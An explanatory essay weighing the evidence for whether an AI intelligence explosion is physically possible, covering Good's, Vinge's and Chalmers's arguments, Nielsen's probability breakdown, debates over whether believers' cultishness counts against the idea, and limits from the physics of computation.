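# Is an Intelligence Explosion Physically Possible? The Evidence, Apart from What People Believe

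## What an intelligence explosion is and what it would mean for one to be possible

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. Each improved system is a better AI researcher than its predecessor, so the next improvement comes sooner or is larger, and this continues until machines are far more capable than people. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it can run without an explosion if each round yields less than the one before. Many writers also use the term "technological singularity" for the era-changing event that an explosion would bring about.

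For most of its sixty years, mainly science fiction writers and a handful of academics discussed the idea, but it is now a policy issue. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, reads their letter as implying that the companies are close to fully automating that research.

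### Good's argument and Vinge's

The classic statement of the idea is I. J. Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing as a precursor. Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble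 powers".

Good's argument relies heavily on its definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Anyone who grants that such a machine exists has already granted that machines can match and exceed people at everything, including design. The word "better" also doesn't specify how much better. Good's steps show that the machine would beat human designers, but not that each round of improvement would be as large as the previous one or come quickly. The difficulty of finding the next improvement might increase by more than the machine's extra ability can offset.

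Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge argued that once such an intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up, and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He compared this change to the one that separated people from other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try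 out "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a similar gap.

Vinge's singularity is the point past which existing models of the world are no longer useful for forecasting. He wrote that if he was wrong, people would see hardware performance begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The result would be very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up".

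### Chalmers's three steps

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so a doubter has to say which one fails. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has one premise for reaching each level, and each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

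Chalmers's equivalence premise is that there will be AI within centuries, a timetable he deliberately keeps cautious. He supports the premise by pointing out that the brain appears to be a machine that engineers could copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

The extension premise is that AI+ will follow AI within decades. Whether it holds depends on how people first reach AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying a brain is not extendible beyond a certain point either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people who reach human level by training a system can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This expectation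 is reasonable given the history of software, but it assumes that human level is not some kind of ceiling.

The amplification premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. Intelligence then increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations, since 1.1^49 is about 107. Now suppose instead that the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence then keeps rising forever but never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

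Both sequences are recursive self-improvement, but only one explodes. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, an objection that the philosopher David Thorstad has since developed much further. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence because it is a single comparison and concerns one invention rather than a sustained series of them.

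Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on intelligence being a single thing, which some people doubt it is. The argument requires a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. It also requires that some capacity people care about rise along with the self-amplifying one. Chalmers suggests programming ability as the self-amplifying capacity. Whether skill at science, politics or war would rise with it is a separate, open question.

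Three claims come out of all this, and each can be true while the one after it is false:

- Machines can match human thought.
- Machines can exceed human thought.
- The improvement can feed on itself, fast.

If human intelligence were at an upper limit, machines could match it but not exceed it, though Chalmers remarks that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached exactly that limit. Machines could also be better than every human researcher while their gains shrank from round to round, as in the halving sequence. "Exceed" can mean either faster or better. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

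### Why nothing has to become infinite

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Some versions of the argument include such a point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published one in 1996. In his version, computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the researchers, who are AI systems running on the computers they improve. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the first takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The model therefore has a finite-time singularity, which means that a quantity in it reaches infinity by a fixed date.

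No real computer will do that, but a series that stops after ten rounds keeps nearly everything of interest. Ten doublings take just under four years, the last of them about a day and a half, and leave the machines 1,024 times as fast as at the start. If each round also made them 10 percent more intelligent, as Chalmers adds to the example, they would end up about 2.6 times as intelligent. The laws of physics rule out the infinite series, as Chalmers says, but leave room for speed and intelligence to go far beyond the human level before reaching any limit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls a rapid rise far beyond human level an intelligence explosion and infinite intelligence in finite time an intelligence singularity, so an argument that rules out the singularity does not rule out an explosion.

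An intelligence explosion can be defined precisely as a large but finite speedup that someone could measure. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for example, asked researchers about a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years.

### What "AI improving AI" consists of

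Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and engineers build today's leading systems that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the core of such a system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model through methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model is called inference. A "reasoning" model uses extra computation during inference to work through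 intermediate steps before it answers. An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Improvements used to come mostly from larger pre-training runs, but since early 2025 more of them have come from post-training and from extra computation during inference.

Research on these systems is ordinary technical work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the available computing power. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, monitor them, fix bugs, improve efficiency and assemble datasets.

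"AI improving AI" means AI systems doing these tasks. The systems produce a better training method, a better dataset or a faster chip, and the benefit arrives with the next model, so the popular picture of a program that rewrites its own code while it runs is mostly misleading. Each cycle therefore includes thinking, coding, experiments and usually some training. The length of a cycle, called the generation time, depends on the slowest of these steps as well as on how clever the researcher is.

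That is why the loop need not explode even when AI does most of the work. Toner and colleagues describe several courses it could take. AI might at first make research 20 percent more productive, then ten times, then a thousand times, as each better system takes over tasks that its predecessor could not handle. With the same automation, progress might instead peter out because the research yields too little per unit of compute to produce the next advance. Or some part of the job, such as running data centers or conceiving new research programs, might be hard to automate and slow everything else down to its pace. The workshop's participants disagreed about which to expect, and Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence gathered in advance will settle it.

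### Logically possible, physically possible, feasible, likely

People who dispute whether an explosion is "possible" often have different standards in mind.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A Zeno machine, for example, is a logically possible computer that does its first step in half a second, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, would allow one, but modern physics as a whole raises severe barriers, so a Zeno machine is very probably physically impossible.

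Something is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone can or will bring it about. Hutter's example of a planet converted into "computronium", the best computer that a given amount of matter could theoretically form, seems physically possible. To be feasible, it would have to be something engineers could do with resources people could obtain, and it is nowhere near that.

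Something can be feasible and still be unlikely. For example, the world's governments could have every large data center switched off by tomorrow evening without any new technology, but nobody expects them to.

Chalmers's defeaters could make a feasible intelligence explosion unlikely. He suspects that the ones most likely to prevent it are motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves decline to build the next generation or prevent others from doing so. Vinge, by contrast, wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely lets another get there first. His argument is about politics and competition, and no finding in physics or computer science could establish it.

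### Nielsen's decomposition

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer on science, proposed a way of putting numbers on the question. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits Vinge's scenario into three events. A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence and soon far surpass people. C is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. If C can happen only when B does, and B only when A does, then

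p(C) = p(C|B) p(B|A) p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. Nielsen does not defend a single value for any factor. He asks how low a reasonable skeptic could go and how high a reasonable enthusiast, and then offers a narrower range for people of moderate views.

| Quantity | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
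| p(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| p(C), the product | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.012 to 0.51 |

The widest range for the probability of the singularity therefore runs from 0.2 percent to just over 70 percent, and the moderate range from about 1 to 50 percent. Nielsen defends the limits on the grounds that people are often overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100 percent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. He argues that to put p(A) at 0.01 or 0.99, a person would need a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with what computers do, and he did not think anyone had that insight.

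This argument is more useful for challenging certainty than for estimating probabilities. Not knowing how something works isn't enough reason to give it a one-in-ten chance, and many poorly understood proposals deserve much less. The floor of 0.1 needs positive support, and Nielsen's essay provides little. The chain of events also omits some routes. Vinge's list includes routes through biology and computer networks that bypass A, and Chalmers points out that a system well below human level overall could start the loop if it were good enough at improving itself. Counting those routes would raise the total probability.

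Nielsen's breakdown is still useful, because anyone who puts the probability of the singularity below one in 500 has to say which factor is lower than Nielsen allows, and why. The explosion itself is event B, and its probability is just p(A) times p(B|A), which is between 1 and 81 percent on Nielsen's widest ranges. These are probabilities of an explosion happening within a century, which is a stricter standard than physical possibility. A proof that physics forbids an explosion would set p(B|A) to zero, but a proof that physics allows one would only remove that reason for setting it to zero.

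Three kinds of evidence bear mainly on p(A): the human brain, the theorems and philosophical arguments that are supposed to show machines cannot think as people do, and the measured performance of AI systems. The relevant evidence for p(B|A) is how much computation physics allows beyond what a brain performs, what mathematical models imply about returns to research, and what happens when AI systems do AI research today. Expert opinion and the record of past forecasts bear indirectly on every factor, since an expert's estimate is only as good as the evidence and judgment behind it. Very little of this evidence bears on p(C|B), which depends on whether skill at AI research carries over to manufacturing, medicine or politics. Participants in the Georgetown workshop were divided on whether it does.

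## Whether bad reasons for a belief count against the thing believed

Much of the public argument about an intelligence explosion is about the people who believe in one. A typical exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where many of them write, concerned the Zizians, whom the journalist Max Read describes as a rationalist cult linked to at least six killings since 2022. "Rationalist" here refers to the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better, many of whose members expect superhuman AI. One commenter wrote that any account of the Zizians was incomplete unless it dealt with the "explicitly cultic" circle of singularity believers they had come from. Another replied that this was fair but was no argument against the technology. "Nature simply doesn't care how we think about it", the second commenter wrote, and one group's foolish ideas about AI would not make it impossible.

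The critic did not quite say that a violent group's origins count against an intelligence explosion. The complaint about where the group came from could be entirely right even if an explosion were a year away. But the critic went further and called the forum itself a milder cult with no connection to the real world. Many people who hear that will conclude that the forum's predictions are also false, and the reply addresses that conclusion.

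### The separation argument

Written out in steps, the reply runs as follows:

1. Whether an intelligence explosion is physically possible depends only on the laws of nature.
2. The laws of nature do not depend on the character, motives or sanity of anyone who believes in an explosion.
3. So nothing about the believers can make an explosion possible or impossible.
4. The critic has pointed only to facts about the believers.
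5. So the critic has given no reason to think an explosion impossible.

Believers cannot alter physics, but their cultishness could still be evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because a fact can be a good reason to expect something without influencing it. A falling barometer, for example, is a good reason to expect a storm, though it doesn't cause one. Dismissing the cultishness as irrelevant therefore requires a further premise, that the believers would have been just as cultish if an explosion were impossible. That is often plausible, but it has to be checked in each case.

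The genetic fallacy is the error of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who credits Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel with the term, gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany had restricted smoking, and the tobacco industry was quick to bring this up when Western countries considered bans much later. The history is irrelevant because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

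Reasoning from the origin of a belief is sometimes sound. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) describes the forms that work. If a belief came from a process that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, such as looking at a cat from two metres away in daylight, then it is probably true. The corresponding argument against a belief needs a process that is wrong more often than it is right, and Klement thinks such processes are rare. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but so is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, and it still gets half of them right. Showing that a belief came from wishful thinking may therefore show that the believer isn't justified in holding it, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true.

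Klement allows a few exceptions, one of which matters here. An astrologer's very detailed prediction about a person's life is almost certainly wrong, because a detailed prediction can fail in so many ways. The same is true of detailed predictions about machines. "Computers will bring back the dead by 2045" would very probably be false if picked at random, whereas "an intelligence explosion is physically possible" is a much broader claim and could more easily be right by luck. The first prediction is improbable because of its detail, whoever makes it.

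Yudkowsky named a related principle *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* in December 2007. A question can have many wrong answers, so nobody can find the right one just by believing the opposite of what fools think. His 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy* explains when the source of an idea stops mattering. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists have since confirmed it so thoroughly that it would not matter if he had got it from a fraudulent medium. When the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky says, people need to consider where their ideas came from and should reconsider everything they learned from a source they no longer trust. He adds that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over any analysis of the people involved.

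The intelligence explosion falls between these cases. Technical arguments exist, so they should come first, but nobody has confirmed the idea the way chemists confirmed the benzene ring. In the LessWrong thread, the critic was asked for technical arguments.

Another participant asked whether the critic thought that no computer could ever replicate a mind, that intelligence could not produce better tools, or that automating the economy would hardly matter. A good argument for any of these claims about machines would be an objection to the explosion itself.

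### What the critics attack

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the comparison with religion in the most detail. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) compares ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with the popular books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and give them glorified bodies in which to live for ever in a new kingdom. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the evolution of technology will soon overcome the limits of the body. People will copy their minds into machines and live for ever in cyberspace, and computers will simulate the dead so accurately that they in effect return. Both stories present the outcome as inevitable.

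Geraci writes that the predictions matter "whether or not they are plausible" because they shape public discussion of robotics, and he does not conclude that they are false. His discussion of Japan, however, bears on how good the believers' reasons are. In Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas are part of the culture, Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories introduced robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese engineers knew as much about robots as American ones did. If people with the same technical knowledge expect different futures because they grew up around different religions, their expectations are poor evidence about the technology. This is a good argument against taking Kurzweil's word for mind uploading or the resurrection of the dead. It weakens Good's argument, which relies on neither, much less.

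In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, describes more recent cases. One is Way of the Future, a church for the worship of an AI godhead, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities, closed in 2021 and revived in 2023. Another is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future superintelligence tortures everyone who failed to help bring it into existence. Epstein thinks humans evolved religious patterns of thought to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future, and that the technology industry keeps reproducing them. He may well be right, but people can also be anxious about things that are really going to happen, so his explanation would work equally well if superintelligence were on its way.

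A more careful accusation is that belief in the singularity is fideism, which means belief that rests on faith instead of argument. The philosophers who make it put the singularity in the same class as the miracles of the Christian creeds, because all are weighty, unseen and remote in time. They look for a proof or a body of observations to support the belief and find neither. They criticize only the believers' justification, and explicitly decline to conclude that the singularity won't happen. They come close to objecting to the claim itself when they suggest that human minds might compute things no ordinary computer can, in which case AI could never match people. But they offer this only as a possibility nobody has ruled out, to show that Chalmers's first premise is uncertain.

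Vinge answered that strict proof is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who forecast technology can rarely run the decisive experiment in advance. They have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. This seems right, since a standard that counts singularity believers as fideists would also count most people who plan for events decades away. The accusation is fair against anyone who claims to be certain or names the year. It was also stronger in 2012, when the philosophers published it, than it is now that researchers can observe AI systems doing AI research.

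Émile Torres, a philosopher, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, are more worried about what the believers might do. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs that are popular in Silicon Valley. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, explains what the letters stand for:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves.
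- Extropianism and cosmism are near-synonyms for the belief that people should settle space and create new kinds of mind.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism is the belief that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

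Torres calls the bundle "a new, secular religion" and considers it profoundly dangerous, asking what believers would refuse to do if they thought the result would be paradise. This objection concerns the consequences of holding a belief. Someone could accept it in full and still think an intelligence explosion possible, and the danger would arguably be greater if one were. Torres also takes the power of technology seriously, having written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

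Brennan replies that people do not hold these beliefs as a package, since many who worry about AI reject transhumanism. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, which Brennan finds natural, not sinister. Most of the practices Torres objects to, such as raising money and advising governments, are common to every social movement. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because people who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, while those who don't will worry more about climate change. Brennan slightly overstates the case by saying that philosophy hardly matters, since how much people care about future generations affects how they respond to a small risk of extinction. But that concerns what to do about the risk, whereas whether machines can improve themselves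 explosively is a factual question, which calling the believers religious does not help to answer.

### Radium, reactors and atomic cars

The commenter who said that nature does not care used radioactivity as an example. Doctors once prescribed radium, enthusiasts wanted a reactor in every car, and opponents thought any nuclear power station would be the next Chernobyl. The commenter's point was that all of them were foolish, yet atomic bombs and reactors work anyway. The history partly supports this.

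Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of radium in 1898. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that it gives off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour, which no chemical reaction could sustain. Businesses were soon selling radium as a source of health. One product, Radithor, was water with radium dissolved in it. Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist, started drinking it in the late 1920s after he hurt his arm, and drank about 1,400 bottles. The radium collected in his bones, and he lost most of his jaw before he died in 1932.

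Frederick Soddy, who had helped Ernest Rutherford show that radioactive atoms turn into other elements, told the public that people who learned to release the energy in atoms could transform deserts and thaw the poles. H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's work for *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel featuring atomic power and atomic bombs. Neither man knew how to release the energy. In September 1933 Rutherford, by then the leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists' experiments at the time used far more energy to fire particles at atoms than they got back.

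Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had read Wells's novel the year before, was in London when he saw a newspaper report of the speech. He soon thought of a way round the problem. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could break up two more atoms, then four, and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would do this, and the ones he tried did not. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons split uranium. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

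In the late 1950s Ford exhibited a scale model of an atomic car, the Nucleon, but atomic cars never reached the market. The US government spent about a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft before giving up in 1961. No law of physics rules out either machine. But a reactor needs heavy shielding and cooling, and larger ones are more economical, so reactors suit power stations and submarines much better than family cars.

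The same wave of enthusiasm included a correct prediction (nuclear power), a lethal error (radium tonics), and an idea that was physically possible but never practical (atomic cars). Knowing how excited people were would not have helped anyone tell these apart. Nor would knowing who they were, since a novelist was right where the greatest expert was wrong, and science fiction helped inspire the idea of the chain reaction.

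The analogy is also weaker because physicists had measured the heat from radium before most of the enthusiasts appeared, so the energy was certainly there and the open question was how to release it. Nobody had such a measurement for an intelligence explosion when Good and Vinge were writing. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but it is not an example of runaway self-improvement.

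Other cases suggest that bad reasons do count against the thing believed. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced a new kind of radiation, called N-rays, that turned out not to exist. He looked for them by watching for a faint spark to get slightly brighter in a dark room, and dozens of other scientists reported seeing the effect too. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that was essential to the experiment. The observers kept reporting the same results. Cold fusion followed a similar course in 1989, when two chemists in Utah announced nuclear fusion in a jar of water and other laboratories could not reproduce it.

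Anyone can pick an example that makes believers look good, such as radioactivity, or foolish, such as N-rays. One example can refute the claim that real technologies never attract cranks, but it can't show how often they do. To measure that, someone would have to list proposed technologies before anyone knew whether they worked, record which had fanatical followers, and compare how those with and without such followers turned out. A list made from memory would be biased, because people remember successes such as nuclear power and forget most of the failures.

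### When the origin of a belief is evidence

Probability theory gives the missing premise of the separation argument an exact form. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem then says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an intelligence explosion is feasible. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 20 percent.

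Yudkowsky applied this to flying saucers. Many embarrassing people believe in them, but he wrote that "this cannot possibly be Bayesian evidence against the presence of aliens" unless aliens would suppress saucer cults. The cults are about equally likely to exist whether or not aliens have visited, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The table applies the same method to an intelligence explosion, with made-up probabilities.

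| What the person learns | Probability if an explosion is feasible | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 20 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some believers have formed a cult | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 20 percent |
| An engineer with a good record says it is feasible | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 43 percent |
| Someone who would say so regardless says it is feasible | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 20 percent |
| A company that profits from the idea says it is feasible | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24 percent |
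| The idea comes with promises typical of failed predictions | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 8 percent |
| A long search for a proof of impossibility finds none | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 33 percent |

The origin of a belief matters most when the belief is the evidence. When Econlib (2011) quoted Yudkowsky's passage, a reader pointed out that saucer cults are a reason to be more sceptical of reported sightings, since the witnesses may be cultists. The LessWrong post *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* develops the point with two Mormon archaeologists. One claims that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The claims sound equally strange, but Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the first, so the second archaeologist is more likely to have found evidence. If many Mormons turned out to read their scripture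 as teaching the Zulu theory too, her paper would no longer be interesting.

In the table, hearing the engineer raises a person's probability from 20 to 43 percent. If she turns out to be a devotee who would have said the same thing whatever the facts, the person should go back to 20. The accusation about her character rightly lowers the probability, but not below 20 percent, because it only removes support that her testimony seemed to give.

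The accusation of cultishness has most force against treating the number of believers as evidence. If ten engineers reach the same conclusion independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3^10, or 59,049, which raises a probability of 20 percent to more than 99.99 percent. If nine of them took the view from the tenth, the combined ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 43 percent. People in a close community who all read the same few writers are much closer to the second case. A critic who shows that believers in an explosion learned the idea from each other has therefore given a good reason to put little weight on their number.

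To go below 20 percent, a critic needs evidence that is more common when such claims are false. The record of a whole class of predictions can provide it. Suppose that one in ten true claims about future technology comes with a promise of immortality within the speaker's lifetime, and that three in ten false ones do. The likelihood ratio is then one third, and 20 percent falls to about 8. But someone who arrived at 20 percent by looking at the record of failed predictions would be counting that record twice. The answer also depends on the choice of class, since "technologies that promise salvation" has a worse record than "machines that take over a human skill", and an intelligence explosion belongs to both. Finally, most failed predictions were wrong about the date or the cost. A forecast of atomic cars by 1980 was wrong even though reactors work, so failures of that kind are weak evidence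 about what is physically possible.

A reader's comment on *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* adds another kind of evidence. If many people badly want to find support for a claim and have looked for years with little success, the support probably isn't there. This applies both to believers, who have had sixty years to improve on Good's argument, and to people who would like to prove that machines can never think as humans do. For example, someone might put the probability that an explosion is feasible at 20 percent, and think that if it were not feasible, there would be a 50 percent chance that the people seeking a sound proof would have found one by now. Their failure to find one would then raise the 20 percent to 33 percent.

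### Sceptics' motives and companies' profits

The same rule applies to sceptics' motives. One defender of the singularity answered the charge of fideism by saying that such critics start from an intuition that humans are special and then look for arguments. Some no doubt do, and others may be protecting a reputation or find the subject embarrassing. Since people with these motives would be sceptical whether or not an explosion is feasible, their scepticism is weak evidence that it isn't, and exposing their motives is no evidence that it is. Rutherford was wrong even though his reasons for the "moonshine" remark were respectable.

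Companies that build AI have a financial interest in making it sound powerful. If they would probably say that an explosion is coming whether or not it was true, their saying so is only weak evidence, as the table shows. But it still counts slightly in favor, so "they only say that to sell their product" is a reason to stay near 20 percent, not to go below it.

A reader of *The Genetic Fallacy* proposed a stricter rule: heavily discount any argument from a group that profits from persuading people, however good its evidence looks. In his example, a drug company's scientists work honestly to show that a drug does not cause the side effect most likely to stop it. They spend nearly all their thinking on that side effect and miss another that nobody had considered. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company, where staff may choose to measure the tasks on which their models are improving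 fastest, so outsiders should ask what the company did not test. But the rule goes too far when it disregards the quality of the evidence. If other people can repeat the measurement and get the same answer, the company's motives no longer matter much.

Commercial interests can also favor opposite claims. A company gains from investors expecting explosive progress when it is raising money, and from seeming harmless when legislators are considering restrictions. A critic can therefore attribute whatever it says to self-interest. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative, because fewer people would make them if they were false. The employees who asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research seem to have been arguing against their employers' immediate interests, although the request also advertises how capable their employers'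 products are.

### What belief can change

The laws of nature determine what is possible, but people have to build an AI system before it can improve itself. Their beliefs affect whether they try, how much they spend and what the law allows.

Nuclear physics again shows that a belief can affect what people try to build without affecting what is physically possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely Szilard's work, that warned President Roosevelt about uranium bombs. By the end of the war the United States had spent about two billion dollars on building them. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got a result that made it look useless for a reactor, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi's reactor in Chicago used purified graphite and worked. Historians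 disagree about how much difference Bothe's mistake made to the German project.

Geraci likewise argues that a society that lets hidden theology guide its discussion of robotics also accepts that theology's reasons for funding robots, whether or not its predictions are accurate. He cites Singularity University in California, which opened with the help of such ideas. Vinge, who did more than most to spread them, was not worried by the role of faith. He thought that entrepreneurs without any faith would have fewer failures, but that the world would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations.

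Belief in an intelligence explosion can also help prevent one. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and supports a hypothetical treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that continue it. Torres, who regards Yudkowsky's movement as a dangerous religion, also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. If governments took this advice, they might prevent an explosion because so many people had believed it could happen. This would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, and an explosion would remain as physically possible as before.

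## Evidence from the physics of computation

A machine that thinks has to compute, and computing takes energy, space and time. Physicists have worked out roughly how much computation the laws of nature allow for a given amount of matter and energy. These limits are many orders of magnitude above what present machines achieve. Silicon chips, wires and power stations have much lower limits, and the industry could reach some of them within decades.

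### The energy needed to erase a bit

A bit is a unit of information that can be 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The basic laws of motion are one-to-one, which means that two different states of a closed system never turn into the same state. So when a computer erases a bit, the difference between an old 0 and an old 1 has to survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements they could be in, by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat of at least

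E = kT ln 2

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published a lower limit on the energy needed to erase a bit of information. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed on Earth, because even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder chip saves.

The limit applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains the difference in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so a computer can undo it, and it requires no minimum amount of energy. An AND operation outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the operation loses information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations can perform any computation.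 Engineers have since built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. Even a reversible computer makes errors, however, and getting rid of them takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit.

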